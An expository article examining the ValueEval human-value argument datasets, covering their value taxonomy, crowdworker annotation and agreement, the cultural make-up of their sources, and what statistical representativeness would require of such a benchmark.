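# What a value-annotated language benchmark can claim to represent: cultural coverage, annotator background and the limits of representativeness

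## What is a value-annotated benchmark, and what do the ValueEval datasets contain?

A value-annotated benchmark is a set of texts that people have labelled with the human values each text appeals to, such as security, tradition or equality. Researchers use it to score automatic classifiers by measuring how well the values they predict for each text match those labels. They want such classifiers for tasks such as studying how values differ across large bodies of text or finding arguments that suit a particular audience.

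ValueEval is a family of these datasets. Researchers based mainly at German universities released the first in 2022 and extended it in 2023 for a public competition. Kiesel (2024) then announced a successor, with texts in nine languages, in *ValueEval'24 dataset release (version 2024-02-13)*.

The first dataset contains arguments from a pan-African news site, a Chinese question-and-answer site, an Indian debate blog and a large US collection, but crowdworkers in the United States assigned all the labels. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) present the mix as a test of whether classifiers still work on unfamiliar sources, and they add that no part represents the culture it comes from. Even as a test of classifiers, though, a score is meaningful only if the labels are right, and it is far from obvious that readers in the US can correctly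 label a Chinese or a South African argument. Judging the paper's position requires knowing what counts as a value, how arguments are labelled, and whose arguments they are.

### Values and Schwartz's circle

Kiesel and colleagues take their definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1994 listed five features of a value. A value is a belief, concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, holds across situations, guides how people choose and judge, and has a rank relative to a person's other values. Security and independence meet these conditions, but Schwartz's examples of thirst and a liking for blue ties do not.

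The ranking matters because most people endorse most values in the abstract. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of someone who argues that social media is good because it makes life easier, even if it makes people less polite. A reader has to recognise that a comfortable life is worth having to follow this argument, but also has to rank comfort above politeness to accept it, so two people who share both values can still disagree.

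Arguments seldom name the values they rely on to persuade. For example, the claim that every criminal should face prosecution mentions no value, but it persuades only people who care about something further, such as proper behaviour or a safe country. Annotators, and later the classifier, have to identify these implied values.

Schwartz derived his values from needs that he considered universal to individuals and societies. He also proposed that the values have fixed relations to one another, based on how well people can pursue them together. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. For example, power is next to achievement and opposite concern for the welfare of others. Two broad conflicts organise the circle. Openness to change opposes conservation (keeping to tradition, rules and security), and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence,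 which covers care for other people and for nature.

A value-annotated benchmark needs a value taxonomy, a fixed list of values from which annotators can choose. Kiesel and colleagues started from the 2012 version of the theory by Schwartz and co-workers. They compared it with three other widely used lists and with a sample of their own arguments, and added nine values. The resulting 54 values fall into 20 categories. Each value has a name that starts with "be" or "have", such as "be creative", "be honoring elders", "have wealth" or "have a stable society". "Tradition" contains two values, respecting traditions and holding religious faith, while "Security: personal" contains five, among them good health and a comfortable life. Kiesel and colleagues also added one category to Schwartz's scheme, "Universalism: objectivity". Its two values, being logical and having an objective view, are the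 only added values that they could not tie directly to the universal needs behind Schwartz's categories.

Some of the 54 values are broad. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, the web page of the 2023 competition, lists the kinds of argument that fall under each one. "Have a stable society" covers arguments for keeping the existing social structure and arguments for preventing disorder. "Have social recognition" covers both gaining respect and avoiding humiliation. Annotators therefore have to judge what a speaker wants instead of only matching words.

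Kiesel and colleagues chose a taxonomy backed by cross-cultural research, hoping it would make the dataset better suited to different cultures. 41 of the taxonomy's 54 values link to items in the World Values Survey, which has collected people's value priorities in 51 territories. In principle, a researcher could compare the values in a region's arguments with those its inhabitants report in surveys. How meaningful that comparison would be depends on how the arguments and labels were produced.

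### How one argument gets its labels

Every item in the dataset consists of a conclusion, a premise and a stance, which records whether the premise supports or attacks the conclusion. In one item from the African part, the conclusion is that South Africa's COVID-19 lockdown was too strict, the stance is "in favor of", and the premise is that the lockdown's economic effects have been huge and have fallen hardest on already vulnerable people.

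The annotator sees the argument as a scene in which someone argues for the conclusion by giving the premise, and answers a yes/no question about it for each of 54 values in turn. For equality, the question is whether the speaker, if asked "Why is that good?", might answer "Because it is good to have equality". The final labels for the lockdown argument are having a comfortable life, having a stable society and having equality, although none of these phrases appears in the premise. The argument is also assigned each value's category, so it counts as an appeal to "Security: personal", "Security: societal" and "Universalism: concern".

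The word "might" in that question means that annotators judge which justification would be plausible, and nobody checks with the person who wrote the text. Their judgment depends on how they picture the speaker. The interface explained some unfamiliar topics. For example, annotators of the Chinese arguments got a short explanation of the "996 overtime system", a work schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The instructions also told annotators to expect between one and five values per argument and to avoid assigning more than ten.

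Kiesel and colleagues designed the annotation interface for speed, with keyboard shortcuts, and report that annotators took an average of two minutes and 40 seconds per argument. With 54 questions per argument, that is about three seconds per question, including the time spent reading the argument.

Three people answered all the questions for each argument, and they often disagreed. Kiesel and colleagues combined their answers using MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical model that Dirk Hovy and co-authors introduced in 2013. MACE assumes that every annotator sometimes knows the right answer and sometimes guesses. It estimates how often each one guesses and gives more weight to those who guess less, whereas a majority vote would weight all three equally. These estimates rest only on how the annotators agree with each other, so if all three misread an argument in the same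 way, MACE produces a wrong label with high confidence.

Krippendorff's alpha is the usual measure of how far annotators agree. It is defined as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that annotators actually show and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if they gave the same mix of answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance is important here because nearly all the answers are no. Two people who each said yes to a random tenth of the arguments would agree on 82% of them without having read a word.

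The classifier gets a different measure, the F1-score, which combines precision (how many of the labels it assigns are right) with recall (how many of the right labels it finds). Suppose 12 arguments in a test set carry the label for tradition. A classifier marks 10 arguments as appeals to tradition, and 6 of these are among the 12. Its precision is 6/10, or 0.6, and its recall is 6/12, or 0.5. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

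F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

ValueEval averages this figure over all values or categories, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. The best classifier of 2022 averaged 0.25 on the US test arguments. That average covers 53 of the 54 values, because none of those arguments carried the label "be neat and tidy". The score measures agreement with the fused labels, so a classifier that understood an argument better than the annotators did would lose points where its answers differed from those labels.

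### The 2022 dataset

The first dataset, Webis-ArgValues-22, has 5,270 arguments: 5,020 (95%) in the US part, 100 in the Chinese part, 100 in the Indian part and 50 in the African part. Kiesel and colleagues used territories as stand-ins for cultures. Existing collections of arguments were almost entirely Western, so they had to gather the other parts themselves, which kept those parts small. Students from the territories who worked with the research groups recommended the three non-US sources as authentic, but had no say in what the labels should be.

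The US arguments came from IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, a dataset of 30,497 short arguments. Crowdworkers were each asked to write one argument for and one against a position on one of 71 controversial topics, and other crowdworkers rated the arguments for quality. Kiesel and colleagues kept arguments with a quality score of at least 0.5 and reworded the topics as conclusions. Since each writer had to argue both sides, the arguments show what people can say for a position, which may differ from what they believe.

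The Indian part comes from Group Discussion Ideas, an English-language blog that collects pros and cons on subjects in the Indian news to help readers prepare for group discussions. The researchers took 100 premises and conclusions unchanged from its page of controversial debate topics for 2021.

The researchers intervened more in the other two parts. The African arguments come from recent editorials on African Arguments, a pan-African news platform. The researchers could often copy the premises word for word, but the editorials usually didn't state their conclusions, so the researchers pieced them together from several sentences. For the Chinese part, they picked out key points from answers on the recommendation and hotlist pages of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and translated them into English by correcting a machine translation. A US annotator who judged one of these items therefore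 read a condensed English version worded partly by the researchers.

The parts also differ in how many subjects they cover. The 100 Chinese premises come from some users of one website and address only 12 conclusions. The 50 African premises address 23, while the Indian part has 40 conclusions and the US part has 71.

This makes the counts of values in each part hard to interpret. Having a stable society is a labelled value in 42% of the African arguments and 23% of the US ones, and a world at peace is one in 26% of the African arguments and none of the Chinese. No argument in the three non-US parts carries the label "be honoring elders", and no Chinese argument has either of the two tradition values. The topics, the websites, the labels and the small numbers could each produce such gaps, so the counts are weak evidence that elders and tradition matter little in Chinese or African argument.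 In a part with 50 arguments, one argument changes a percentage by two points.

### The 2023 extension

For the next round, the team wanted more varied data. Alshomary, Kiesel and colleagues (2022) posted a call on a mailing list for language researchers, explaining that the suitable datasets they knew focused on US or Western topics. They asked for collections of 50 to 1,000 pairs of statements in English, translated if necessary, on issues from other parts of the world or from other genres. Contributors would become co-authors. The organisers would handle the annotation themselves, and the call did not ask for annotators from other parts of the world.

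In *ValueEval*, his updates to participants, Kiesel (2022) describes how the organisers reshaped texts sent in by several groups to fit the existing format, sent them to crowdworkers and then checked the results. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) documents the resulting 9,324 arguments from six sources.

| Source | Arguments | Share | Preparation of the texts | Use in the competition |
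|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs (crowd-written arguments, US part of the 2022 data) | 7,368 | 79.0% | Topics reworded as conclusions | Training, validation, test |
| Conference on the Future of Europe (EU online platform) | 1,098 | 11.8% | Conclusions from proposals, premises from comments | Training, validation, test |
| Group Discussion Ideas (Indian debate blog) | 399 | 4.3% | Light rewording and shortening where necessary | Training, validation, test |
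| Nahj al-Balagha (Islamic religious texts) | 279 | 3.0% | Extraction from a Farsi version, then translation | Extra test set |
| Zhihu (Chinese question-and-answer site) | 100 | 1.1% | Paraphrase and translation, unchanged from 2022 | Extra validation set |
| The New York Times (12 editorials on the pandemic) | 80 | 0.9% | Selection of especially clear arguments | Extra test set |

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues write that the extension quadruples the share of arguments from a non-US background, from 5% to 20%. This is correct, since 1,876 arguments (20.1%) come from sources other than IBM and the New York Times. But 1,098 of these come from the Conference on the Future of Europe, a platform for public debate on the direction of the European Union. The other 778 come from Indian, Chinese and Islamic sources. The share of arguments from outside both the US and Europe therefore less than doubled,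 from 4.7% to 8.3% of the dataset.

Even the European part is narrow, because it includes only proposals in English. Users of the platform could submit proposals in any of the EU's 24 official languages, but the researchers didn't have time to include those in other languages.

The training data is even less varied. It contains no Chinese or Islamic arguments, because the organisers reserved both for testing classifiers on unfamiliar material. Of its 5,393 arguments, 226 are Indian, 591 come from the European platform and 4,576 come from the IBM collection.

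The arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha went through the most steps before annotation. The book collects sermons, letters and sayings attributed to Ali ibn Abi Talib, a central figure of early Islam who lived in the seventh century. It was compiled in Arabic some centuries later. A team that included researchers at two universities in Iran worked from a Farsi translation and drew 302 premises from it, 181 verbatim and 121 condensed. They worked out the conclusions themselves and reworded a few premises to oppose their conclusions. After setting aside 23 unclear cases, they had 279 arguments for annotation.

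The first version of *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the last step, into English, as manual translation, whereas the final version says that native speakers of Farsi reviewed a machine translation. Either way, Farsi speakers prepared the texts that crowdworkers in the US interpreted. In *Secondary test set available*, Kiesel (2023) introduced the set to participants as a very different kind of argumentation. In his example, the conclusion is that silence is always good, and the premise is that the wise man keeps his tongue behind his heart and the fool his heart behind his tongue. An annotator has to work out what this image means before deciding which value the argument serves.

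The table does not include the 50 African arguments from 2022, which are no longer in the dataset. The team removed 651 of the original 5,270 arguments because their conclusions appeared in the new test set. That should have left 4,619, but the first version of the paper reports 4,569 arguments carried over, exactly 50 fewer. Webis' *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset*, the research group's own description of the data, also identifies sources in its item codes by the letters A, C, D, E, F and G, with no B.

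The 2023 dataset was meant to widen the range of cultures, but it has no African source, and neither version of the paper explains why. In the December 2022 release notice, *dataset release*, Kiesel (2022) told participants that the Chinese arguments had moved to a separate validation set but did not mention the African ones. Licensing may explain the omission, though this is a guess. The archive record for *Webis-ArgValues-22* (2022) lists the African Arguments texts, alone among the four parts, under a licence that forbids commercial use, while the 2023 dataset's licence permits it. But legal obstacles did not always lead the organisers to drop a source. They got around the copyright on the New York Times editorials by giving participants a program that fetches the texts from the Internet Archive.

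### The annotators and their agreement

Kiesel and colleagues recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 98%, and a location in the United States, which served as a proxy for good English. After a trial round with manual checks, the researchers chose 27 people to label most of the data. For the 2023 extension, they invited the same 27 back, and 13 returned. Each of the 4,780 new arguments received three annotations, so those 13 people labelled about 1,100 arguments each on average.

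The researchers deliberately gathered no further personal information about the annotators, such as where they grew up, which languages they speak at home, or what religion they have, if any. Both papers nevertheless describe them as Western based only on their location. This is probably accurate for most of them, but a worker in Houston may have been born in Lagos or Chengdu, and in groups as small as 27 and 13, a handful of such people could affect the labels. Without knowing the annotators' backgrounds, nobody can check whether those who knew a text's culture read it differently from those who did not.

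Agreement among the annotators was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.49 over the 54 values in 2022 and was 0.41 for the new arguments of 2023. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. If annotators say yes to a value for one argument in ten, an alpha of 0.49 means that when one annotator says yes, a second will also say yes about 54% of the time. With an alpha of 0.41, this falls to about 47%.

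Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, which led annotators to confuse some of them. That is believable at three seconds per question. The papers do not report alpha separately for each source, so it is impossible to tell whether US readers disagreed more over the Chinese or Islamic arguments than over the American ones. The 2022 figure almost entirely reflects US texts, which make up 95% of the data. Alpha may have been lower in 2023 because the European and Indian premises are on average about twice as long as those from the IBM collection, the religious texts are harder, and only about half of the annotators came back.

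The religious texts seem to have caused problems. In December 2022, Kiesel (2022) told participants in *Early-bird submission deadline approaching* that the team was re-annotating the optional second test set and would not have it ready by the early deadline. According to the first version of the paper, conclusions in the Nahj al-Balagha and New York Times sets often mention values, which confused some crowdworkers.

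As a remedy, one of the co-authors, an expert on human values, reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers had disagreed, according to the final paper. In the first version, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues wrote that the review covered every argument from the Nahj al-Balagha and The New York Times, plus those for which MACE was about evenly split between yes and no. These two test sets account for 359 of the 727 arguments, and the other 368 came from elsewhere. Neither version identifies the expert or reports how many labels changed. Classifiers are therefore scored on the Islamic arguments against labels from a few US crowdworkers, as corrected by one researcher.

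One argument in the dataset suggests that the review did not catch everything. Eighteen arguments have no value label, which Mirzakhmedova and colleagues take to mean that they involve no ethical judgement. Twelve of these come from the New York Times editorials, and many simply report facts about vaccines or infection rates, so the absence of a value makes sense. Five come from the Nahj al-Balagha. The conclusion of one of these is that we should be kind to everyone. Its premise is that readers should fill their hearts with kindness because other people are either their brothers in religion or their equals in creation. This argument has no label even though the taxonomy includes "be loving", "be helpful" and "have equality".

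## Which cultures do such datasets cover, and what would representing one require?

A dataset covers a culture if it contains any texts from it, however few and however researchers chose them. The 2022 ValueEval data covers China in this sense because it includes 100 arguments from Zhihu. Representing a culture is much harder, because the sample must let researchers infer facts about a stated population, such as how often people in China appeal to social stability when they argue. Even a million Zhihu answers would not be representative unless researchers could say which population the answers stand for and how they relate to it.

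Kiesel and colleagues deny that any part of their dataset represents its culture, but they don't say which of the several meanings of "represents" they have in mind.

### The meanings of "representative"

In 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published a survey of how journalists, scientists and other statisticians used the term "representative sample". They identified nine meanings, as Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem note in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (2009). Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, explains six of them and remarks that Kruskal and Mosteller found more confusion in the statistical literature than in newspapers. Writers sometimes use the term only as praise, to assure readers that the sample will not mislead them, without giving evidence. Four other meanings describe properties that someone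 collecting arguments might want.

In one sense, a representative sample is a miniature of the population, with the same characteristics in the same proportions. An exact miniature is impossible in practice. Ochsner repeats a calculation in which eight ordinary variables, including sex, region, occupation and income, are each divided into a few categories. This gives 57,600 combinations, and a survey would need at least one person for each. Even a rough miniature requires deciding which characteristics matter. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a group that tries to set up a congress representing all of humanity. Its members cannot settle whether a Uruguayan rancher also represents men with red beards, and they find that the only perfect congress is the world itself.

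A sample can also be called representative if it covers the population's variety, with at least one case from every relevant group, in any proportion. This is stricter than cultural coverage because it requires a list of the groups within a culture and a text from each. It suits researchers who want to measure something separately for each group, since a proportionate sample may contain too few members of small groups. Chasalow and Levy mention face-analysis researchers who use "user-representative" for test sets with equal numbers from every subgroup. The two ideals would lead to different versions of ValueEval. China and India's actual share of the arguments is 4%. Their share would be more than a third in a miniature of the world's population, and half if the arguments were split equally between the four parts of the 2022 dataset.

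Other researchers look for a typical case. In the 1920s, Helen and Robert Lynd studied Muncie, Indiana, for their book *Middletown*. Chasalow and Levy recount that the Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but also chose Muncie for its small Black and foreign-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Black students' answers out of a table on schoolchildren's opinions. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the country. This sense of "representative" is the closest to how Kiesel and colleagues chose their sources, since they relied on students from each territory to recommend websites as authentic. A student who knows a website well can still have a particular idea of whose arguments count as authentic.

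The last meaning concerns estimation. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, quotes the definition that the statistician Jerzy Neyman gave in 1934. Suppose researchers want to know a quantity X in a population, such as the share of arguments that appeal to stability. They draw a sample Σ and calculate a lower limit X₁(Σ) and an upper limit X₂(Σ). Neyman called the sampling method representative if the statement

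X₁(Σ) ≤ X ≤ X₂(Σ)

is wrong in no more than a fixed proportion ε of samples, whatever the population is like. With ε at 5%, these limits are the familiar 95% confidence interval. The definition applies to the method of drawing samples, so nobody can establish that a sample is representative in this sense just by looking at what it contains.

Zhao thinks this standard is unrealistic for much of social science, where researchers can rarely draw random samples. He argues that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all the relevant features, however researchers obtained it. This would be a more practical goal for a collection of arguments, because researchers could set quotas for topics, genres, regions and writers' ages instead of sampling at random. But they would have to know which features affect the values people appeal to, and Neyman objected to such methods mainly because they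 rest on assumptions that are seldom true or seldom known to be true.

Ochsner adds that representativeness is a property of a particular estimate, so the same data can be adequate for one question and misleading for another. The Chinese arguments are enough to show that some people on Zhihu appeal to a stable society, but may be useless for estimating how common such appeals are in China.

### What would "Chinese arguments" be a sample of?

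Survey researchers begin with a target population, the group they want to learn about. They then need a sampling frame, a list to draw from. The textbook *Bit by Bit* defines coverage error as the difference between the people on the list and the target population. Every member of the population also needs a known chance of being selected, called its selection probability. These probabilities can differ. If researchers know they were twice as likely to pick one kind of argument as another, they can correct for it by giving the first kind half the weight.

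The target population for the Chinese part of ValueEval is hard to define. It could be every argument that people in China make in a year, spoken or written. It could be every public argument written in Chinese, which would add Taiwan, Singapore and the diaspora but leave out private conversations. Researchers interested in influence might prefer the arguments that people in China read or hear, and would then count one post with a million readers for more than a thousand posts with none. A much narrower choice would be the answers on Zhihu. There is no reason to expect the same mix of values in all of these populations.

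Only the narrowest of these populations has an obvious sampling frame, the website's own archive. Even there, the selection probabilities are unknown, because the researchers chose answers by hand from the recommendation and hotlist pages. Answers that the site was not promoting at the time could not be selected, and a hotlist from another month would have had different topics.

### How much 100 arguments can tell

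Suppose, generously, that the 100 arguments were a random sample of Zhihu. "Have a stable society" is a label on 30% of them. If each argument were an independent draw, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points, giving a range from 21% to 39%.

But the arguments are not independent, because they share only 12 conclusions. Someone who argues about internet privacy will tend to raise the same few concerns as others arguing about it. The second argument on a topic therefore adds less information than the first. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

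design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of arguments per conclusion and ρ is the correlation between the labels of arguments that share a conclusion. For the Chinese part, m is 100/12, or 8.33. Kiesel and colleagues don't report ρ, but 0.2 is a plausible value for illustration. The design effect is then 1 + 7.33 × 0.2 = 2.47, so the 100 arguments contain as much information as about 40 independent ones. The margin grows to 14 points, and the range is now 16% to 44%.

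The same calculation gives the following results for all four parts of the 2022 dataset, again with ρ at 0.2:

| Part | Arguments | Conclusions | Labelled "have a stable society" | Effective sample | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 50 | 23 | 42% | 40 | ±15 points |
| Chinese | 100 | 12 | 30% | 41 | ±14 points |
| Indian | 100 | 40 | 17% | 77 | ±8 points |
| US | 5,020 | 71 | 23% | 336 | ±4 points |

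The 50 African arguments provide about as much information as the 100 Chinese ones because they are spread over more conclusions. For the same reason, a team with time to collect another 100 arguments would learn more from new topics than from more arguments on the existing 12. Repetition reduces the information per argument most in the US part, where the 5,020 arguments average about 71 per conclusion.

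The 7-point gap between the Chinese and US parts is well within the uncertainty, so it is not good evidence of a difference even between these two sources. The African figure can be distinguished from the US one at this value of ρ. However, these margins could easily be too small. The formula assumes that every conclusion has the same number of arguments, and an uneven spread or a higher correlation would increase the design effect. If all arguments on a topic had identical labels, the Chinese part would be equivalent to only 12 independent arguments and its margin would be 26 points.

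### Why more arguments from one website would not help

A margin of error covers only chance. *Sample Surveys*, an encyclopedia article, describes it as the uncertainty that one can reasonably ascribe to accidental variations. If Zhihu's users differ systematically from the rest of the population, the total error has a second component:

average squared error = bias² + p(1 − p) / n

where p is the true share of arguments on Zhihu that appeal to stability, n is the effective sample size, and bias is the gap between that share and the share in the target population. Collecting more arguments reduces only the last term. Suppose that arguments on Zhihu appeal to stability 10 points less often than arguments in China generally. A sample of 100 would be off by about 10 points on average, and so would a sample of 10 million. The larger sample would just have a tiny margin of error around the wrong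 figure.

The best-known example of this problem is a 1936 American election poll. The magazine *Literary Digest* contacted more than 10 million people, mostly found through telephone directories and car registrations, and 2.4 million replied. Zhao reports that the poll predicted 43% of the vote for Franklin Roosevelt, who won 62%. With 2.4 million independent answers, the margin of error from chance alone would have been less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the forecast was wrong by 19 points. The usual textbook explanation is that the lists favoured wealthier people. Zhao notes another explanation, which is that many of the people contacted did not reply.

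Additional data can even make an estimate worse. Schouten and colleagues studied a 1998 Dutch survey in which interviewers spent a second month pursuing people who had not responded in the first. This raised the response rate from 47% to 60%. According to official registers, 15.0% of the sample had at least one parent born outside the Netherlands. Among those who responded, the figure was 12.9% after one month and 12.5% after two. In the second month, the interviewers had mostly reached people like those who had already responded.

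A larger collection from Zhihu could have the same defect, since the users who already write the most are the most likely to supply the additional arguments. Adding different sources would help more if researchers knew roughly how much weight to give each, but five websites for educated city-dwellers might all be biased in the same direction.

### Territory and language as stand-ins for culture

So far, "Chinese" has meant "from China", which uses territory as a proxy for culture. That proxy is especially crude for the African part, whose 50 arguments are too few to include one from each of Africa's more than 50 countries. All of them come from editorials on a single English-language platform, which leaves out anything written only in Arabic, Swahili, Hausa or French. The Indian part also comes from an English-language source, although most Indians do not speak English.

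In 2024, Muhammad Farid Adilazuarda and co-authors surveyed more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead measured proxies such as nationality, language, food or etiquette. In 2025, Naitian Zhou, David Bamman and Isaac Bleaman criticised this reliance on proxies, arguing that national boundaries hide differences within countries and that a fixed test cannot follow a culture as it changes. More recent work still uses countries but often acknowledges the problem. In *SoS*, a 2026 study of image generators, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher use country names as proxies but warn that culture does not map neatly onto national borders.

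The more a country's inhabitants disagree about values, the more is lost by treating the country as one culture. In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), Fischer and Schwartz compared three large survey datasets, which used different values questionnaires and together included about 169,000 people. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two used representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* (2014), Schwartz summarises the result by saying that values vary much more within countries than between them.

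Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the variation in how much people care about tradition lies between countries and 90% lies within them. The typical difference between two people is then proportional to √(2 × 0.9), or 1.34, if they come from the same country, and to √2, or 1.41, if they come from different countries. The second figure is only about 5% larger, so knowing that a writer is Chinese would reveal little about how much that writer values tradition.

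The finding seems to extend to the concrete acts and events that people associate with a value. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* reports a study in which participants in different countries gave examples of values. For most examples, differences within countries again outweighed differences between them. Where countries did differ, the researchers could often link the difference to people's circumstances.

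These results count against the idea that a few sources could reveal "the" values of a country. They also make a representative sample harder to obtain, because most of the variety it would need to capture lies within the country, between generations, regions, classes and religions. But they suggest that labelling texts from abroad may be more feasible than it first appears, if people in different countries recognise and rank values in similar ways. Both inferences need some caution because the surveys asked people how important values are to them, which may differ from what they appeal to when persuading others. For example, an atheist in a religious town might still cite scripture at a council meeting.

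Researchers also disagree about what a culture's values are. A common approach is to average its members' answers. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) object in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* that averages hide how values are combined and opposed within a culture, and propose describing the distribution instead. A country split between people who revere tradition and people who despise it can have the same average as a country where everyone is indifferent, though people in the two countries would argue about tradition very differently.

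In 2014, Schwartz instead proposed treating culture as an underlying system of norms that justifies how a society's institutions work, without assuming that individuals share its values. On this view, even a perfect random sample of personal arguments would be only indirect evidence about a culture. Laws, school rules or the reasons officials give for decisions might be better evidence. A benchmark's creators therefore have to decide what they mean by culture before they can say which texts would represent one.

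### Where other datasets get their texts and labels

A value-annotated benchmark involves two groups of people, those who wrote the texts and those who labelled them, and either group can be culturally narrow. ValueEval and other datasets about values and norms combine these groups in different ways.

Several well-known datasets draw both their texts and their labels largely from American sources. ETHICS, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), tests whether models can predict moral judgements about short scenarios. Social Chemistry 101, by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues, collects everyday rules of behaviour, and ValueNet reuses its scenarios with labels from Schwartz's theory of values. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus labels tweets with moral concerns such as care and loyalty. ValuePrism, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, lists the values, rights and duties at stake in thousands of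 situations, with a language model doing most of the labelling.

In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether language models can adapt their style, such as how directly they criticise someone, to what people in a given country consider appropriate.

| Dataset | Origin of the texts | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| ValueEval, 2022 | US crowdworkers; African, Chinese and Indian websites | Crowdworkers in the US |
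| ValueEval, 2023 | Mostly US crowdworkers; also European, Indian, Chinese and Islamic sources and a US newspaper | Crowdworkers in the US, with corrections by one expert |
| ETHICS | Mostly scenarios by crowdworkers; some Reddit posts | Crowdworkers in the US, Canada and Great Britain |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Reddit, a US advice column and short stories by crowdworkers | Crowdworkers in the US |
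| ValueNet | Scenarios from Social Chemistry 101 | Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | English tweets, mostly about US events | Annotators trained by a US research group |
| ValuePrism | Situations that users entered into an online demo of a moral-judgement model | GPT-4, with checks by crowdworkers |
| Culturally-Aware Conversations | 48 English conversations written by OpenAI's o3 model and edited by the researchers | 24 people, three for each of eight countries |

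ValueEval has the most varied texts of the datasets in the table, but its annotators are as narrow a group as those of most others. For Culturally-Aware Conversations, people from eight countries judged the same conversations, none of which came from those countries. Each conversation has five possible replies, ranging for example from proud to humble, and participants chose the one that best fitted their own norms. Because everyone saw the same texts, differences between countries cannot come from the choice of topics or websites, as they can in ValueEval.

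The dataset has its own sampling problem, however, because three people represent each country. Havaldar and colleagues recruited them from their own university and from Prolific, an online recruitment platform for studies, and chose countries where Prolific has many users. They placed the five replies on a numerical scale and calculated an accepted range for each country and conversation as the mean of the three ratings plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations, which would contain the middle half of a normally distributed population. But three ratings are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Even for a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval would run from about half the estimated standard deviation to more than six times it.

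A model's answer counts as correct if it falls within a country's range after rounding, so a country whose three participants disagreed is easier to get right. Havaldar and colleagues found that five language models averaged 64% accuracy for the US and for the Netherlands but 49% for India, and concluded that the models adapt best to Western norms. Some of the gap could come from which three people represented each country, though the conclusion may well be true. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge the small number of annotators and call for a larger study.

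## Can a benchmark test robustness without representing the cultures its texts come from?

A benchmark can do this, but only if robustness means that a classifier keeps its performance on texts from sources unlike its training data. Testing this requires unfamiliar texts, but Kiesel and colleagues maintain that those texts don't have to be typical of anything. Scores can differ between sources for many reasons, though, and the ValueEval data can't be used to separate the effect of culture, which many readers will think of first, from the others.

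### Why the texts need not be representative

Suppose a classifier does well on American arguments but assigns values almost at random to 100 answers from Zhihu. This shows that it isn't robust, whether or not those answers resemble other Chinese arguments. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the classifier might still fail on the next source. But success on several very different sources is better evidence of robustness than success on more text from a familiar one.

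Having one annotator pool label everything can even be an advantage, because the labelling rule stays fixed while the texts vary. If people in China had labelled the Chinese arguments and people in the US the American ones, a low score on the Chinese part could mean that the classifier handled unfamiliar topics and phrasing poorly. It could also mean that the Chinese annotators applied the 54 values differently from the Americans whose labels the classifier was trained on. With a single pool, the score measures how well a classifier reproduces that pool's labels on unfamiliar sources.

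Many researchers would want to know this. For example, a team studying a million posts from 20 websites might train a few assistants to label values consistently, have them label several thousand posts, and use a classifier to label the rest. The team needs to know whether the classifier would label posts from a new website as the assistants would have.

The researchers also put all arguments with the same conclusion into the same portion of the data, so classifiers never train on a conclusion that appears in the test. Since even the main test set consists of new conclusions, new conclusions can't by themselves explain a lower score on an outside source.

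### Changes in the texts and changes in the right label

Machine learning researchers distinguish two ways in which data can change between training and use. If x is a text and y its label, the probability of encountering the two together is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes which texts occur, and P(y | x) describes which label a given text should have. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on American arguments about school prayer might have to label Chinese arguments about overtime by the same rule. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the right label for the same text is different.

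Suppose US annotators take the saying from the Nahj al-Balagha about the wise man's tongue as an appeal to self-discipline, while Muslims who know the book take it as an appeal to religious faith. A classifier that predicts self-discipline has handled the covariate shift, but it misses what the saying means to those Muslim readers. It would still get full marks on ValueEval, because the only available labels reflect the US annotators' reading.

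To measure concept shift, researchers would need a second group to label the same texts, so they could compare P(y | x) between the two groups. ValueEval has labels from only one pool of annotators, so it can measure covariate shift but not concept shift. Adding more texts, even a representative sample of Chinese arguments, would not change this.

### The 2022 results

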